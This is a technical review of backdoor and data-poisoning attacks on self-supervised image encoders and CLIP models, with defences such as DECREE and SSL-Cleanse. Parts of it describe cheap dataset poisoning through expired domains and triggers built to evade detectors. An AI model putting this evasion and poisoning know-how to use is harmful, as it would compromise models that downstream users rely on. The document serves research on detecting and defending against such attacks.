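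Whether an attack requires a fixed percentage of poisoned images or a fixed number hardly matters for a small dataset, but it matters a great deal for a large one. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have to poison 8.4 million of DINOv3's 1.689 billion Instagram images. If 650 images were enough regardless of dataset size, the attacker would have to poison only one in 2.6 million.

There are reasons to expect both to matter. Suppose a dataset of *N* images contains *m* poisoned ones, and the trainer goes through it *E* times in batches of *B* images. Then

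$$\text{uses of poisoned images in training} = mE, \qquad \text{average number per batch} = \frac{Bm}{N}$$

Adding clean images lowers the poisoning rate without changing the number of poisoned images. With batches of 512 and a rate of 0.5%, each batch contains two or three poisoned images on average. With one poisoned image in 2.6 million, the encoder trains on about 5,000 batches between poisoned images and can unlearn the association between the trigger and the target class in that time. Many of the added clean images may also show the target class without the trigger, which weakens the association further.

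Saha and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned images may matter rather than their share of the dataset, so a few hundred could be enough even in a much larger dataset. Their experiment on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet gives mixed evidence. They poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 training images of Rottweilers, as many as in their 1% experiment on ImageNet-100 but only 0.1% of the larger dataset. In the larger dataset, 2.0% of triggered images were classified as the target class, compared with 34% in the smaller one.

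This suggests that the poisoning rate matters, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 34% is an average over ten target classes, while the 2.0% is for Rottweilers alone. In the larger dataset, many of the wrong predictions also went to other dog breeds. Even so, the backdoor clearly had some effect at 0.1%, since it produced 1,013 false positives, about twenty times the clean encoder's 52. A better test would keep the poisoned images and the classes the same and add only clean images.

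At web scale, the closest evidence comes from an image-text model. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, and trained a CLIP-style model on it. In 60% of cases, the model assigned a chosen picture to the class they wanted. The poisoned share was 0.00025%, 1/200 of the rate at which the patch attack weakened. But the attack targeted one particular picture, which is easier than making a trigger work on any picture, and the captions helped connect the images to the class.

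### Assumptions about the target class

The patch attack and CTRL require the attacker to alter many images of the target class. On ImageNet-100, a poisoning rate of 0.5% means altering half of that class's training images, and 1% means altering all of them. On CIFAR100, which has only 500 training images per class, 1% of the dataset also equals the whole class. An attacker might manage this in a small dataset. But if the target class were dogs in a dataset collected from the web, an outsider could alter only a tiny part of the dog images, and the encoder would learn about dogs mostly from images without the trigger.

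CorruptEncoder needs far fewer pictures of the target class than the patch attack and CTRL. Zhang and colleagues used three instead of 650. When the encoder's user classified a different set of 100 ImageNet classes, CorruptEncoder's success rate was 89.9%, compared with 14.3% for the patch attack and 20.5% for CTRL. However, they took the three pictures from the downstream task's test set. A real attacker would have to find pictures elsewhere and might not know what the user's photographs look like. Three pictures among thousands can't directly raise the measured success much, but they come from the same kind of data on which the attack is later tested.

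To measure what happens when the data match less well, Chen and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2 and took the target class from other datasets. Noisy Alignment's success rate fell from 84.8% to 77.1% for a different set of ImageNet classes, 59.0% for STL10 and 42.9% for CIFAR10. The last two figures are weaker than they look, because chance gives about 10% on those datasets. Clean accuracy also varied between these tasks, so a user couldn't tell from a low score whether the encoder was poisoned or just unsuited to the task.

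Attacks also differ in whether they assume that the pretraining data already contain the target class. Dai and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder did no better than chance on CIFAR10 when the target was "truck", one of the dataset's own classes. They argue that the attack relies on the class being absent, because clean pictures of trucks interfere with the link between the trigger and the class. The patch attack, CTRL and Noisy Alignment assume that the class is present.

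This explanation can't be complete. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the pretraining and downstream data had the same 100 classes, including the target class, yet CorruptEncoder reached 96.2%. CIFAR10's small images, which leave little room for both an object and a trigger, may have contributed to the failure. Either way, an attacker who has to guess what the dataset contains could easily choose an attack that doesn't work on it.

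### Could an outsider poison a web-scale dataset?

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire after the collector has visited them. Anyone who then buys an expired domain controls what later downloads retrieve from it, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. They estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, they bought some of the expired domains, served no images, and counted requests. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

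Whether 0.01% is enough depends on whether the rate or the count matters. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images, sixty times as many as Saha and colleagues used in their main experiment. But their attack had almost no effect at a rate of 0.05%, which is five times higher. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M. Small, old datasets were more exposed. The same money would have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of about 100,000 photographs of faces.

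An attacker who replaces the images on a website has more freedom when the target is a self-supervised image encoder than when it is a model trained on image-text data, because there is no fixed caption for the new picture to contradict. For example, a website that once showed furniture can show dogs with a trigger patch.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched for websites that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, the only real match was a company that buys expired addresses and was showing advertisements. They found no match in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the millions of websites whose images had changed. The search would also miss poisoned images that were already online when the collectors made the list.

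The main safeguard is to check each image against a published hash and discard any that don't match, but this can lose much of the data. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably changed for harmless reasons. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design images to fool them. Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool, but three large datasets released after the first version of their paper did not include hashes.

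If a company trains on images from its own platform, as Meta did for DINOv3, an attacker can't use expired websites and would have to upload images and hope that the company selects them. Saha and colleagues note that a group of attackers could coordinate to post more of them. DINOv3's developers kept about one Instagram image in ten. If they had kept poisoned images at the same rate as others, they would have removed nine tenths of the poisoned images but left the poisoning rate unchanged. Their selection might also have kept poisoned images at a higher or lower rate, since collages and patches are unusual. The attack experiments didn't test this, because the researchers put their poisoned images straight into the training set.

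## What else must an attack hide before its authors call it stealthy?

Researchers use "stealthy" for at least four properties of a backdoor attack, and an attack can have one without the others.

| Property | Who should notice nothing | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility | A user who tests a classifier on ordinary images | Clean accuracy, compared with a clean encoder's |
| Unseen trigger | A person who looks at a triggered image | Scores for how similar the image is to the original, occasionally people's judgements |
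| Ordinary embeddings | A defender who compares embeddings | Distance between triggered and clean embeddings, and how alike the triggered ones are |
| Survival of defences | A defender who runs a particular detector | The detector's hit rate, or attack success after filtering |

*GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses "stealthiness" only for a trigger that people can't see. It counts normal clean accuracy as part of "effectiveness" and surviving defences as "sustainability". *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the embeddings instead and uses a plain white square as its trigger.

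How much a trigger's invisibility matters depends on the attack. In encoder tampering, the images used to plant the backdoor can stay on the attacker's computer. Other people could see the trigger only when someone uses it against a finished classifier, and many classifiers run with nobody watching. Some invisible triggers also require access to the image file because they change every pixel slightly. A sticker on a stop sign is easy to see, but the attacker doesn't need the file because a camera captures the sticker along with the sign.

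### From patches to invisible triggers

Saha and colleagues used patches as triggers, and BadEncoder used a white square that covers about a tenth of a CIFAR10 image. Each trigger looks the same in every image, so a defender can search for one fixed pattern.

GhostEncoder replaces the patch with a hidden message. A network trained for steganography (hiding data in pictures) embeds the same text in every image, but the pixel changes differ from image to image. The attacker then alters the encoder using much the same objectives as BadEncoder, including the utility loss.

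GhostEncoder's results were uneven across datasets. With an encoder trained on CIFAR10, attack success on STL10 was 96.6%, against a baseline of 8.6%, and clean accuracy stayed at 76%. On German traffic signs, attack success was 65.2% and clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 64.9%. On house numbers, attack success was 24.4%, barely above the baseline of 21.0%, and clean accuracy fell by almost six points. Anyone who knew a clean encoder's usual score on traffic signs would notice the 17-point drop, although Wang and colleagues conclude that GhostEncoder doesn't compromise the encoder's utility.

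Invisible triggers from supervised learning do much worse. Wang and colleagues tried two and got success rates between 10% and 12%, about chance level, which they attribute to the lack of labels. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) offers another explanation. Self-supervised training teaches an encoder to ignore its own augmentations, and many invisible triggers resemble them.

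They prove this for an idealised case. Let *S* be the set of augmentations used in training. An encoder *f* is "perfectly trained" if, for every image *x* and every pair of augmentations *A*₁ and *A*₂ in *S*,

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(A_1(x)), f(A_2(x))\big) = 1$$

According to the theorem, nobody can backdoor a perfectly trained encoder with a trigger *T* that belongs to *S*. Since *T* is then one of the augmentations, the triggered image *T*(*x*) has the same embedding as every other augmented copy of *x*, and no classifier built on *f* can treat it differently. For example, if training sometimes turns images grey, an attacker can't use greyness as a trigger for a perfectly trained encoder. The proof treats two embeddings with a cosine similarity of one as identical. Such embeddings are only guaranteed to point in the same direction, but they are identical if all embeddings have the same length.

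No useful encoder is perfectly trained in this sense. If two photographs contain the same patch of white sky, random crops of them can be identical, so a perfectly trained encoder would have to give both photographs the same embedding, whatever else they show.

When the attacker can change the weights, the theorem is also weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. It shows that a perfectly trained encoder can't have such a backdoor, but an attacker who tampers with a finished encoder could make it less than perfect.

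Still, the theorem may explain why triggers that resemble augmentations are difficult to use. Zhang and colleagues tested several existing triggers in BadEncoder in place of the white square. WaNet, which warps an image slightly, had an average success rate of 10.9% across six combinations of pretraining and downstream data. Two Instagram-style colour filters averaged 25.9% and 21.5%. But resemblance to an augmentation doesn't always defeat a trigger. Colour changes are among the standard augmentations, yet one of the filters reached 73% on traffic signs with an encoder trained on STL10.

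The INACTIVE attack searches for a trigger that differs from the augmentations but keeps the image looking like the original. These aims conflict, because a small change is easily mistaken for an augmentation and a large one is visible. When the trigger was not required to differ from the augmentations, attack success on CIFAR10 fell from 99.6% to 67.8%. Dropping the requirement to resemble the original made the triggered images almost unrecognisable, judging by their similarity scores.

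With both requirements, attack success averaged 99.1%. Clean accuracy averaged 73.1%, against 73.0% for clean encoders, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 2.7 points on traffic signs to a rise of 3.3 on house numbers. For four other training methods, Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the backdoored encoders. One of these scored 29% on traffic signs, and without a clean encoder for comparison, the low score could be due to either the attack or the training method.

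### Can similarity scores replace human inspection?

Most papers measure visibility by comparing the triggered image with the original automatically. Four measures are common:

- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of the two images, and equals one when they are identical.
- PSNR measures the average squared difference between pixels on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and is higher when the difference is smaller.
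- LPIPS compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the two images, and is lower when they look more alike to the network.
- FID compares the statistics of such features across two whole sets of images, so it doesn't judge any single image.

PSNR is the easiest to interpret. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and MSE is the mean squared difference, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

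INACTIVE's score of 35.9 on CIFAR10 corresponds to a typical change of about 4 levels per pixel, and the white square's score of 14.1 corresponds to about 50. This average doesn't show that the square changes a tenth of the pixels drastically and leaves the rest unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the triggers. The main evaluations of GhostEncoder, DRUPE (the attack by Tao and colleagues), DSBA and FIDA did not include such a test. For each attack, five participants looked at 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50 triggered versions in random order, and judged whether each image contained a trigger. Someone guessing would be wrong half of the time.

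| Trigger | SSIM (higher is closer) | PSNR (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is closer) | Wrong human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INACTIVE | 0.963 | 35.9 | 0.0090 | 16.3 | 49.5% |
| CTRL | 0.903 | 32.4 | 0.0003 | 71.1 | 29.2% |
| BLTO | 0.842 | 29.7 | 0.0094 | 36.4 | 25.0% |
| Instagram-style filter (Kelvin) | 0.496 | 16.2 | 0.1400 | 96.4 | 11.6% |
| White square (BadEncoder and DRUPE) | 0.836 | 14.1 | 0.0769 | 53.4 | 6.4% |
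| Coloured patch | 0.874 | 16.2 | 0.0964 | 118.3 | 4.9% |

The scores are poor predictors of what the participants noticed. By SSIM, the coloured patch is less visible than BLTO's trigger, yet people recognised the patch almost every time. By LPIPS, CTRL's pattern is far closer to the original than INACTIVE's, but people spotted CTRL's more often. By FID, CTRL is worse than a white square. PSNR does put the three least visible triggers in the right order. The comparison is rough, because the scores are for small CIFAR10 images and the participants saw larger ones.

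The study is small, with 500 judgements per attack, so the 49.5% has a standard error of at least two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues briefed the participants on triggers and on the competing methods. If the briefing didn't also cover INACTIVE, it made the other triggers easier to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that people can still detect slight colour changes in some of INACTIVE's images. The trigger's strength also varies. For one encoder trained with a different method, the triggered images had a PSNR of 23.4, which means pixel values typically changed by about 17 levels.

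### Hiding among clean embeddings

An invisible trigger can still produce conspicuous embeddings. Zhang and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the embeddings of INACTIVE's triggered images were from those of clean images, and found that it rose from 12.8 after 10 rounds of training to 19.0 after 100. They present this as a success because the encoder has learned to recognise the trigger. The same separation could be a warning sign to a defender who can examine embeddings.

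Tao and colleagues had already identified this weakness in earlier attacks. In a BadEncoder model, the average cosine similarity between two triggered images was 0.99, compared with 0.27 for two clean ones. The triggered images were also 14 times as far from the clean images as two random sets of clean images were from each other.

DRUPE therefore aims to move triggered embeddings in among the clean ones and to spread them out. Tao and colleagues measure the first aim by

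$$\text{relative distance} = \frac{\text{distance between clean and triggered embeddings}}{\text{spread of the clean embeddings}}$$

To calculate the distance, they project both sets of embeddings onto many random lines, compare them along each line and combine the results. Dividing by the spread matters because an encoder could otherwise reduce the distance just by squeezing all its embeddings closer together. That would make the encoder less useful, and the triggered images would still stand out.

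Across nine combinations of pretraining and downstream data, the average relative distance was 12.3 for BadEncoder and 0.8 for DRUPE. The average similarity between triggered images fell from 0.96 with BadEncoder to 0.39 with DRUPE, close to the 0.31 for clean images. Attack success fell slightly, from 99.0% to 97.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. The drop in attack success was larger for a zero-shot classifier built on CLIP, from 99.5% with BadEncoder to 91.4% with DRUPE.

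However, if the backdoor works, the triggered embeddings can't completely match the clean ones. On STL10, the classifier labeled 96.7% of DRUPE's triggered images "truck", but only about a tenth of the clean test images show trucks. Anyone who knew the target class could use the classifier's predictions to separate most triggered images from ordinary ones. The embeddings must therefore differ along the directions the classifier uses, and a measure based on random lines can largely miss a difference confined to a few directions. At best, an attacker can make a triggered image's embedding resemble that of an ordinary truck, so a defender who rejected every image classified as a truck would also reject the real ones.

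Tao and colleagues considered defenders who know how DRUPE works. The attack pulls each triggered image towards one of three reference pictures, so images pulled towards the same picture may still have similar embeddings. DECREE, which detects backdoors by searching for a small pattern that makes embeddings similar, could exploit this if it started with images that are all pulled towards the same picture. Tao and colleagues assumed it would need 15 such images and estimated the chance of drawing them at random as (1/3)<sup>14</sup>, or about two in ten million.

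Tao and colleagues' own experiment suggests better odds for the defender. DECREE caught nine of ten DRUPE encoders when 80% of its images came from one group and the rest were random. About a third of the random images would also belong to that group, bringing its share to about 13 images out of 15. About one in 10,600 random draws of 15 images would contain at least 13 from one group, roughly 450 times as many as Tao and colleagues estimated. The odds still favour the attacker, and they would be worse for the defender if DECREE needed larger sets.

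### Several requirements at once

*DSBA*, from March 2026, requires that triggers be imperceptible "across visual, statistical, and frequency domains" and that the attack survive common image changes. It alternates between training a generator, which makes a different trigger for each image, and modifying the encoder. Attack success averaged 96.0%, and clean accuracy stayed within three points of the clean encoder's on all nine combinations of data. SSIM was 0.992 and PSNR was 36.8, both slightly better than for INACTIVE.

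The evidence on embeddings is weaker. One term in DSBA's objective is meant to make triggered embeddings resemble clean ones. Removing it barely changed attack success, clean accuracy or the image scores, and the comparison includes no measure of the embeddings themselves. The main evidence for the resemblance is the two-dimensional plot mentioned earlier, but images that overlap there could still be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

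*DSBA* also reran INACTIVE under its earlier name, IMPERATIVE. Attack success averaged 80.2% on the six combinations both papers tested, compared with the 99.1% Zhang and colleagues reported. Researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to tune an old one carefully, so the true figure may lie in between.

*FIDA*, from August 2026, attacks encoders for faces. Its triggers are thickened eyebrows, red lips, glasses and a beard, added digitally. People can see them, but they are meant to look like normal variation between faces. The right test would be to ask people whether the edited faces look odd, rather than to use SSIM or PSNR, because glasses change many pixels without making a photograph suspicious. Real people also wear glasses and lipstick, so some could set off the backdoor by accident. *FIDA* leaves the question of how often this would happen to future work.

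FIDA is also designed to hide how triggered images respond to noise. In most attacks, the embedding of a triggered image hardly changes when someone adds noise to the image, and some filters look for this stability. FIDA trains the encoder to make triggered embeddings unstable instead. In one experiment, a filter called SymND cut attack success from 99.7% to 1.2% without this training objective, but left it unchanged at 99.8% with the objective. A defender who knew about FIDA could still look for unusual instability. *FIDA* suggests checking whether embeddings jump between neighbouring frames of a video.

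The ranges below are for the main experiments in each attack's own paper. The change in clean accuracy is relative to a clean encoder.

| Attack | Trigger | Tries to hide triggered embeddings? | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostEncoder (2023) | Invisible, varies by image | No | −16.9 to +0.1 | 24–97% |
| DRUPE (2024) | White square | Yes | −1.7 to +18.7 | 96–99% |
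| INACTIVE (2025) | Nearly invisible, varies by image | Only partly | −2.7 to +3.3 | 96–100% |
| DSBA (2026) | Nearly invisible, varies by image | Yes | −2.5 to +2.7 | 93–100% |
| FIDA (2026) | Visible facial feature | Only their stability under noise | −6.0 to +0.6 | 97–100% |

DRUPE's large accuracy gains are all on house numbers, where BadEncoder also raised accuracy. FIDA's six-point loss was on emotion recognition, with an encoder trained on a racially balanced set of faces.

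Whether a backdoored encoder keeps its normal utility also depends on the task. *FIDA* tested one on face retrieval, which ranks photographs by how closely their embeddings match that of a given face. The right person came first in 43.9% of searches, down from 50.9% with the clean encoder, though the same backdoored encoder had shown no loss in classifying race. Retrieval, like zero-shot classification, has no trained layer that could adapt to shifted embeddings. DRUPE's accuracy also failed to carry over to faces. When *FIDA* reran the attack, clean accuracy was 65.6%, more than ten points below the clean encoder's.

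### What "resists defences" means

All of these papers report that their attacks evade defences, but the results cover only the defences and settings their authors chose to test. Some of the claims are weak even for those.

Wang and colleagues conclude, without reporting a test, that DECREE can't detect GhostEncoder. They argue that DECREE relies on attack success rates above 99%, which GhostEncoder doesn't reach. They also list SSL-Cleanse, a method for removing backdoors, among the defences that GhostEncoder withstands. But when they gave SSL-Cleanse the true triggers, it cut attack success on STL10 from 96.6% to 7.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 24.1%. The loss of accuracy makes SSL-Cleanse useless as a repair, but GhostEncoder did not withstand it.

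When a detector uses a fixed threshold, its verdict doesn't show how narrowly an attack escaped. DECREE flags an encoder if the smallest pattern it finds has a relative size below 0.1. The FIDA encoder scored 0.11, so a slightly higher threshold would have caught it, perhaps with more false alarms. The scores for INACTIVE were further above the threshold, ranging from 0.15 to 0.39.

*FIDA* also tested DeDe, which scores individual images. At the threshold set by DeDe's usual procedure, it flagged all but one of 4,558 triggered images, but also 96% of the clean ones. *FIDA* concludes that DeDe can't effectively tell them apart. But at a stricter threshold that flagged 10% of clean images, DeDe caught 46% of the triggered ones, so its scores do partly separate the two. That isn't enough for a filter that has to accept or reject each image, but a user who checks many images could use the scores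 to notice that something is wrong.

Testing an attack against defenders who know about it gives stronger evidence, although the attack's designers still choose what those defenders try. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the colour properties that INACTIVE's trigger exploits, and the attack success rate stayed above 91%. Chen and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack, Noisy Alignment, and the defence disabled the backdoor.

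Results against today's defences can also go out of date quickly. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reproduced DRUPE from its official code with the default settings and built traffic-sign classifiers on the backdoored encoders. An existing detector, MMBD, identified 4% of the classifiers as backdoored, while a modified version of MMBD identified 60%.

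## What can be measured on the encoder itself?

A backdoored encoder may give photographs of a stop sign, a boat and a cat nearly the same embedding if an attacker's sticker appears on all three. A tester can therefore have a program search for a pattern that has this effect on unrelated images, and measure how small a change to the input is enough. This requires no labels, no guess about the downstream task and no test images that contain the trigger.

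Feng and colleagues built DECREE on this idea. They started by comparing the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR10 images with one another, with and without the trigger. These are the average cosine similarities:

| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Without the trigger, the two encoders are hard to tell apart. Adding the trigger makes the embeddings slightly more similar even in the clean encoder, presumably because all the images now share a patch. In the backdoored encoder, it makes them almost identical.

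### Searching for a trigger

A tester doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE looks for one by trigger inversion. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask sets how much of the original image *x* the pattern replaces:

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot t$$

(The formula in the paper has the mask the other way round, but the paper's size measurements are for the replaced part.) Starting from a random candidate, DECREE adjusts *m* and *t* step by step to solve

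$$\text{minimise } \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'_p), f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

Here ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, *N* is the number of images in a batch, and *f* is the suspect encoder. The condition requires the images to have nearly identical embeddings once they all contain the pattern.

Every encoder has some pattern that meets this condition, since a pattern that covers the whole image makes all images the same, but the size of the pattern varies between encoders. DECREE divides ‖*m*‖₁ by its largest possible value to get a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the image that the pattern replaces. It flags the encoder if the score is below 0.1.

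The white square in BadEncoder covers 9.8% of a CIFAR10 image, just under this threshold. On five encoders with that trigger, the patterns DECREE found had an average score of 0.037, less than half the size of the real trigger. Feng and colleagues suggest that an encoder learns only part of its trigger. Patches of other colours, positions, textures and sizes gave scores between 0.012 and 0.082. Clean encoders score higher, but not always by much. One clean ImageNet encoder in the paper scored 0.111.

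The search took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders, while training a single downstream classifier for a conventional scan took about an hour. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 images, but 50 gave almost the same score, and the images didn't have to come from the pretraining data.

A tester can check a low score by looking at the pattern that comes with it and pasting that pattern onto other images to see whether the effect holds. A high score is weaker evidence, because it means only that this particular search found no smaller pattern.

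### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders in which the attacker had tied the trigger to a set of captions instead of a picture. The captions have slightly different embeddings, so the embeddings of triggered images cluster less tightly.

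DECREE correctly flagged 99.1% of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean ones. These two rates are more informative than its overall accuracy of 98.9%, because flagging every encoder in this collection would have been 75% accurate.

The first figure applies to strong backdoors, because for attacks with a target picture, the experiment included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The second figure is based on two false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 6.4%. Even that interval assumes the clean encoders are independent, although the CLIP ones all came from the same download.

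### What an alarm is worth

The chance that a flagged encoder is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are, and nobody knows that figure for public encoders. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and someone scans 100,000 encoders with DECREE. The scan would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 backdoored encoders and wrongly flag about 1,800 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 5% of the roughly 1,900 flagged encoders would be backdoored.

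In general, if π is the share of encoders with a backdoor, *t* the share of those that the scanner catches and *e* its false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)e}$$

About 31% of alarms would be true if the false alarm rate were at the low end of its confidence interval, and about 1.5% if it were at the high end. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that a scanner's rate is this low would require testing about 3,000 clean encoders without a single false alarm, far more than any test described here used.

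When interpreting an alarm, the encoder's origin matters as much as the scanner. If an anonymous account uploaded the encoder and the company estimates a 10% chance of a backdoor before scanning, an alarm raises that estimate to 86%.

In the one-in-1,000 example, a pass is reassuring because only about one in 109,000 encoders that pass would have a backdoor. But this assumes that attackers use the kinds of backdoor DECREE was good at catching. If they use one that it always misses, the chance that an encoder that passes has a backdoor stays at about one in 1,000.

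False alarms remain a problem in larger tests. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, tested a scanner called HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models. HTell feeds random embeddings into the last layers of a finished classifier, not a bare encoder, and checks whether one class gets unusually strong responses. It caught 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the models HTell flagged would be backdoored.

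### Backdoors that DECREE misses

DECREE assumes that the attacker uses the same fixed trigger on every image and that the trigger covers only a small part of it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may miss weaker attacks and pervasive triggers, which spread over the whole image. In their tests, CorruptEncoder scored about 0.08, so DECREE caught it. CTRL, which adds a faint pattern across the image, and the patch attack of Saha and colleagues both scored about 0.23.

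Feng and colleagues say DECREE missed the patch attack because the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in their test. That may not be the whole explanation, because in the Noisy Alignment paper the same attack succeeded about half of the time on ImageNet-100 and DECREE still did no better than chance. Entanglement may be part of the reason, since a small pattern can't push the average similarity up to 0.99 if the encoder still represents the rest of the image when the patch is present.

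Feng and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade DECREE. It escaped detection, but its success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Some later attacks have evaded DECREE with a smaller loss. INACTIVE, for example, had an average success rate of about 99%.

Scanning an encoder only when it is downloaded may not be enough. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor that lies dormant in the released encoder and becomes active only after the user fine-tunes the encoder.

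### Replacing the missing labels

Data poisoning, DECREE's weak spot, is the target of another scanner. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, put DECREE's accuracy on such attacks at about 50%, no better than a coin toss. Their method adapts Neural Cleanse to encoders by replacing its classes with clusters of similar embeddings:

1. It runs unlabelled images through the encoder and sorts their embeddings into *K* clusters.
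2. For each cluster, it searches for a small pattern that gives images from other clusters embeddings like those in this one.
3. It flags the encoder if the pattern for one cluster is much smaller than the rest.

The second step runs twice, once keeping the pattern's area small to find patches, and once keeping the total change in pixel values small to find faint patterns like CTRL's.

For the third step, let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the size of the pattern for cluster *i*. Its anomaly index is

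$$\frac{|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}\big(|x - \mathrm{median}(x)|\big)}$$

and a small pattern with an index above 2 counts as an outlier. If the median size is 40 pixels, for example, and sizes typically differ from it by 5, a pattern of fewer than about 25 pixels sets off the alarm.

The hard part is choosing *K*, the number of clusters. SSL-Cleanse tries several values and calculates a silhouette score for each. For a single image, this score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other images in its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. A standard rule applied to the resulting curve gave 20 clusters for ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. After Zheng and colleagues smoothed the curve by averaging neighbouring values, the rule gave 100. Detection accuracy rose from 50%, which is no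 better than guessing, to 80%. For a collection of images from the web, nobody knows the right number of clusters.

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean encoders and 600 that they had backdoored with the patch attack or CTRL. It classified 81.3% of them correctly, flagging 450 of the backdoored encoders and 74 (12.3%) of the clean ones. At these rates, if one encoder in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 0.6% of flagged encoders would be backdoored. The false alarm rate was 15% on ImageNet-100 and 9% on CIFAR10, perhaps because ImageNet-100 has more clusters and so more chances for an outlier.

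SSL-Cleanse also requires more data than DECREE. Its main results used 10% of the training set, or about 12,700 images for ImageNet-100. In one experiment on CIFAR10, it detected 38 of 50 backdoored encoders with 10% of the training set, but only 28 with 5%. The tester's images presumably must also include the target class, since otherwise no cluster would correspond to it.

With CLIP, a tester can specify classes by name instead of finding clusters. For each class on a list, *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs to search for a faint change to the whole image that sends unrelated photographs to that class. It flags the model if one class is unusually easy to reach. The method is designed for backdoors in a small network that adapts CLIP's text prompts to a task. These attacks leave the encoders unchanged, so scanning the image encoder alone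 would miss them.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. It missed two of the 40 backdoored models and flagged one of the ten clean ones. Flagging every model would have got 40 right, and ten clean models are too few to give a useful false alarm rate. CLIP-Inspector's AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for a version of Neural Cleanse adapted to the same task.

Jindal and colleagues then ran CLIP-Inspector, without changes, on CLIP models with a backdoor in the image encoder, a kind of attack it wasn't designed for. It correctly distinguished backdoored models from clean ones every time, with all three triggers they tried (random noise, a triangle and some text). This is encouraging, though the test was small. Also, in the main experiments, the list of 50 candidate classes always included the attacker's target, which a tester who has to guess might leave out.

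### Comparing one encoder with another

The methods so far examine the suspect encoder alone. Comparing its embeddings directly with those of a separately trained encoder doesn't work well, since the two may differ by a rotation. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, avoid this problem by comparing similarities between images. For each model, they make a table *K* of the similarities between every pair of images, centre it, and calculate

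$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1 K_2)}{\lVert K_1 \rVert \, \lVert K_2 \rVert}$$

This equals one when the two tables agree up to scale, and rotating a model's embeddings doesn't change it.

Lie Detector is designed for a customer who orders the same model from two providers. It searches for a small pattern that makes the two models disagree as much as possible and also makes the suspect model behave as if it were backdoored. It then fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data. Clean fine-tuning tends to weaken a backdoor, so if the pattern's success rate falls by more than 20 points, Lie Detector classifies the model as backdoored.

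Wang and colleagues also ran DECREE on the same CLIP models. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models detected, then the share of clean models flagged.

| Dataset | Attack | DECREE | Lie Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | BadNets (patch) | 87% / 20% | 100% / 0% |
| Caltech101 | Blended (pattern mixed into the image) | 82.5% / 25% | 97.5% / 0% |
| Caltech101 | BadCLIP (designed for CLIP) | 60% / 30% | 95% / 5% |
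| ImageNet | BadNets (patch) | 72.5% / 10% | 95% / 0% |
| ImageNet | Blended | 75% / 15% | 92.5% / 0% |
| ImageNet | BadCLIP | 45% / 20% | 90% / 5% |

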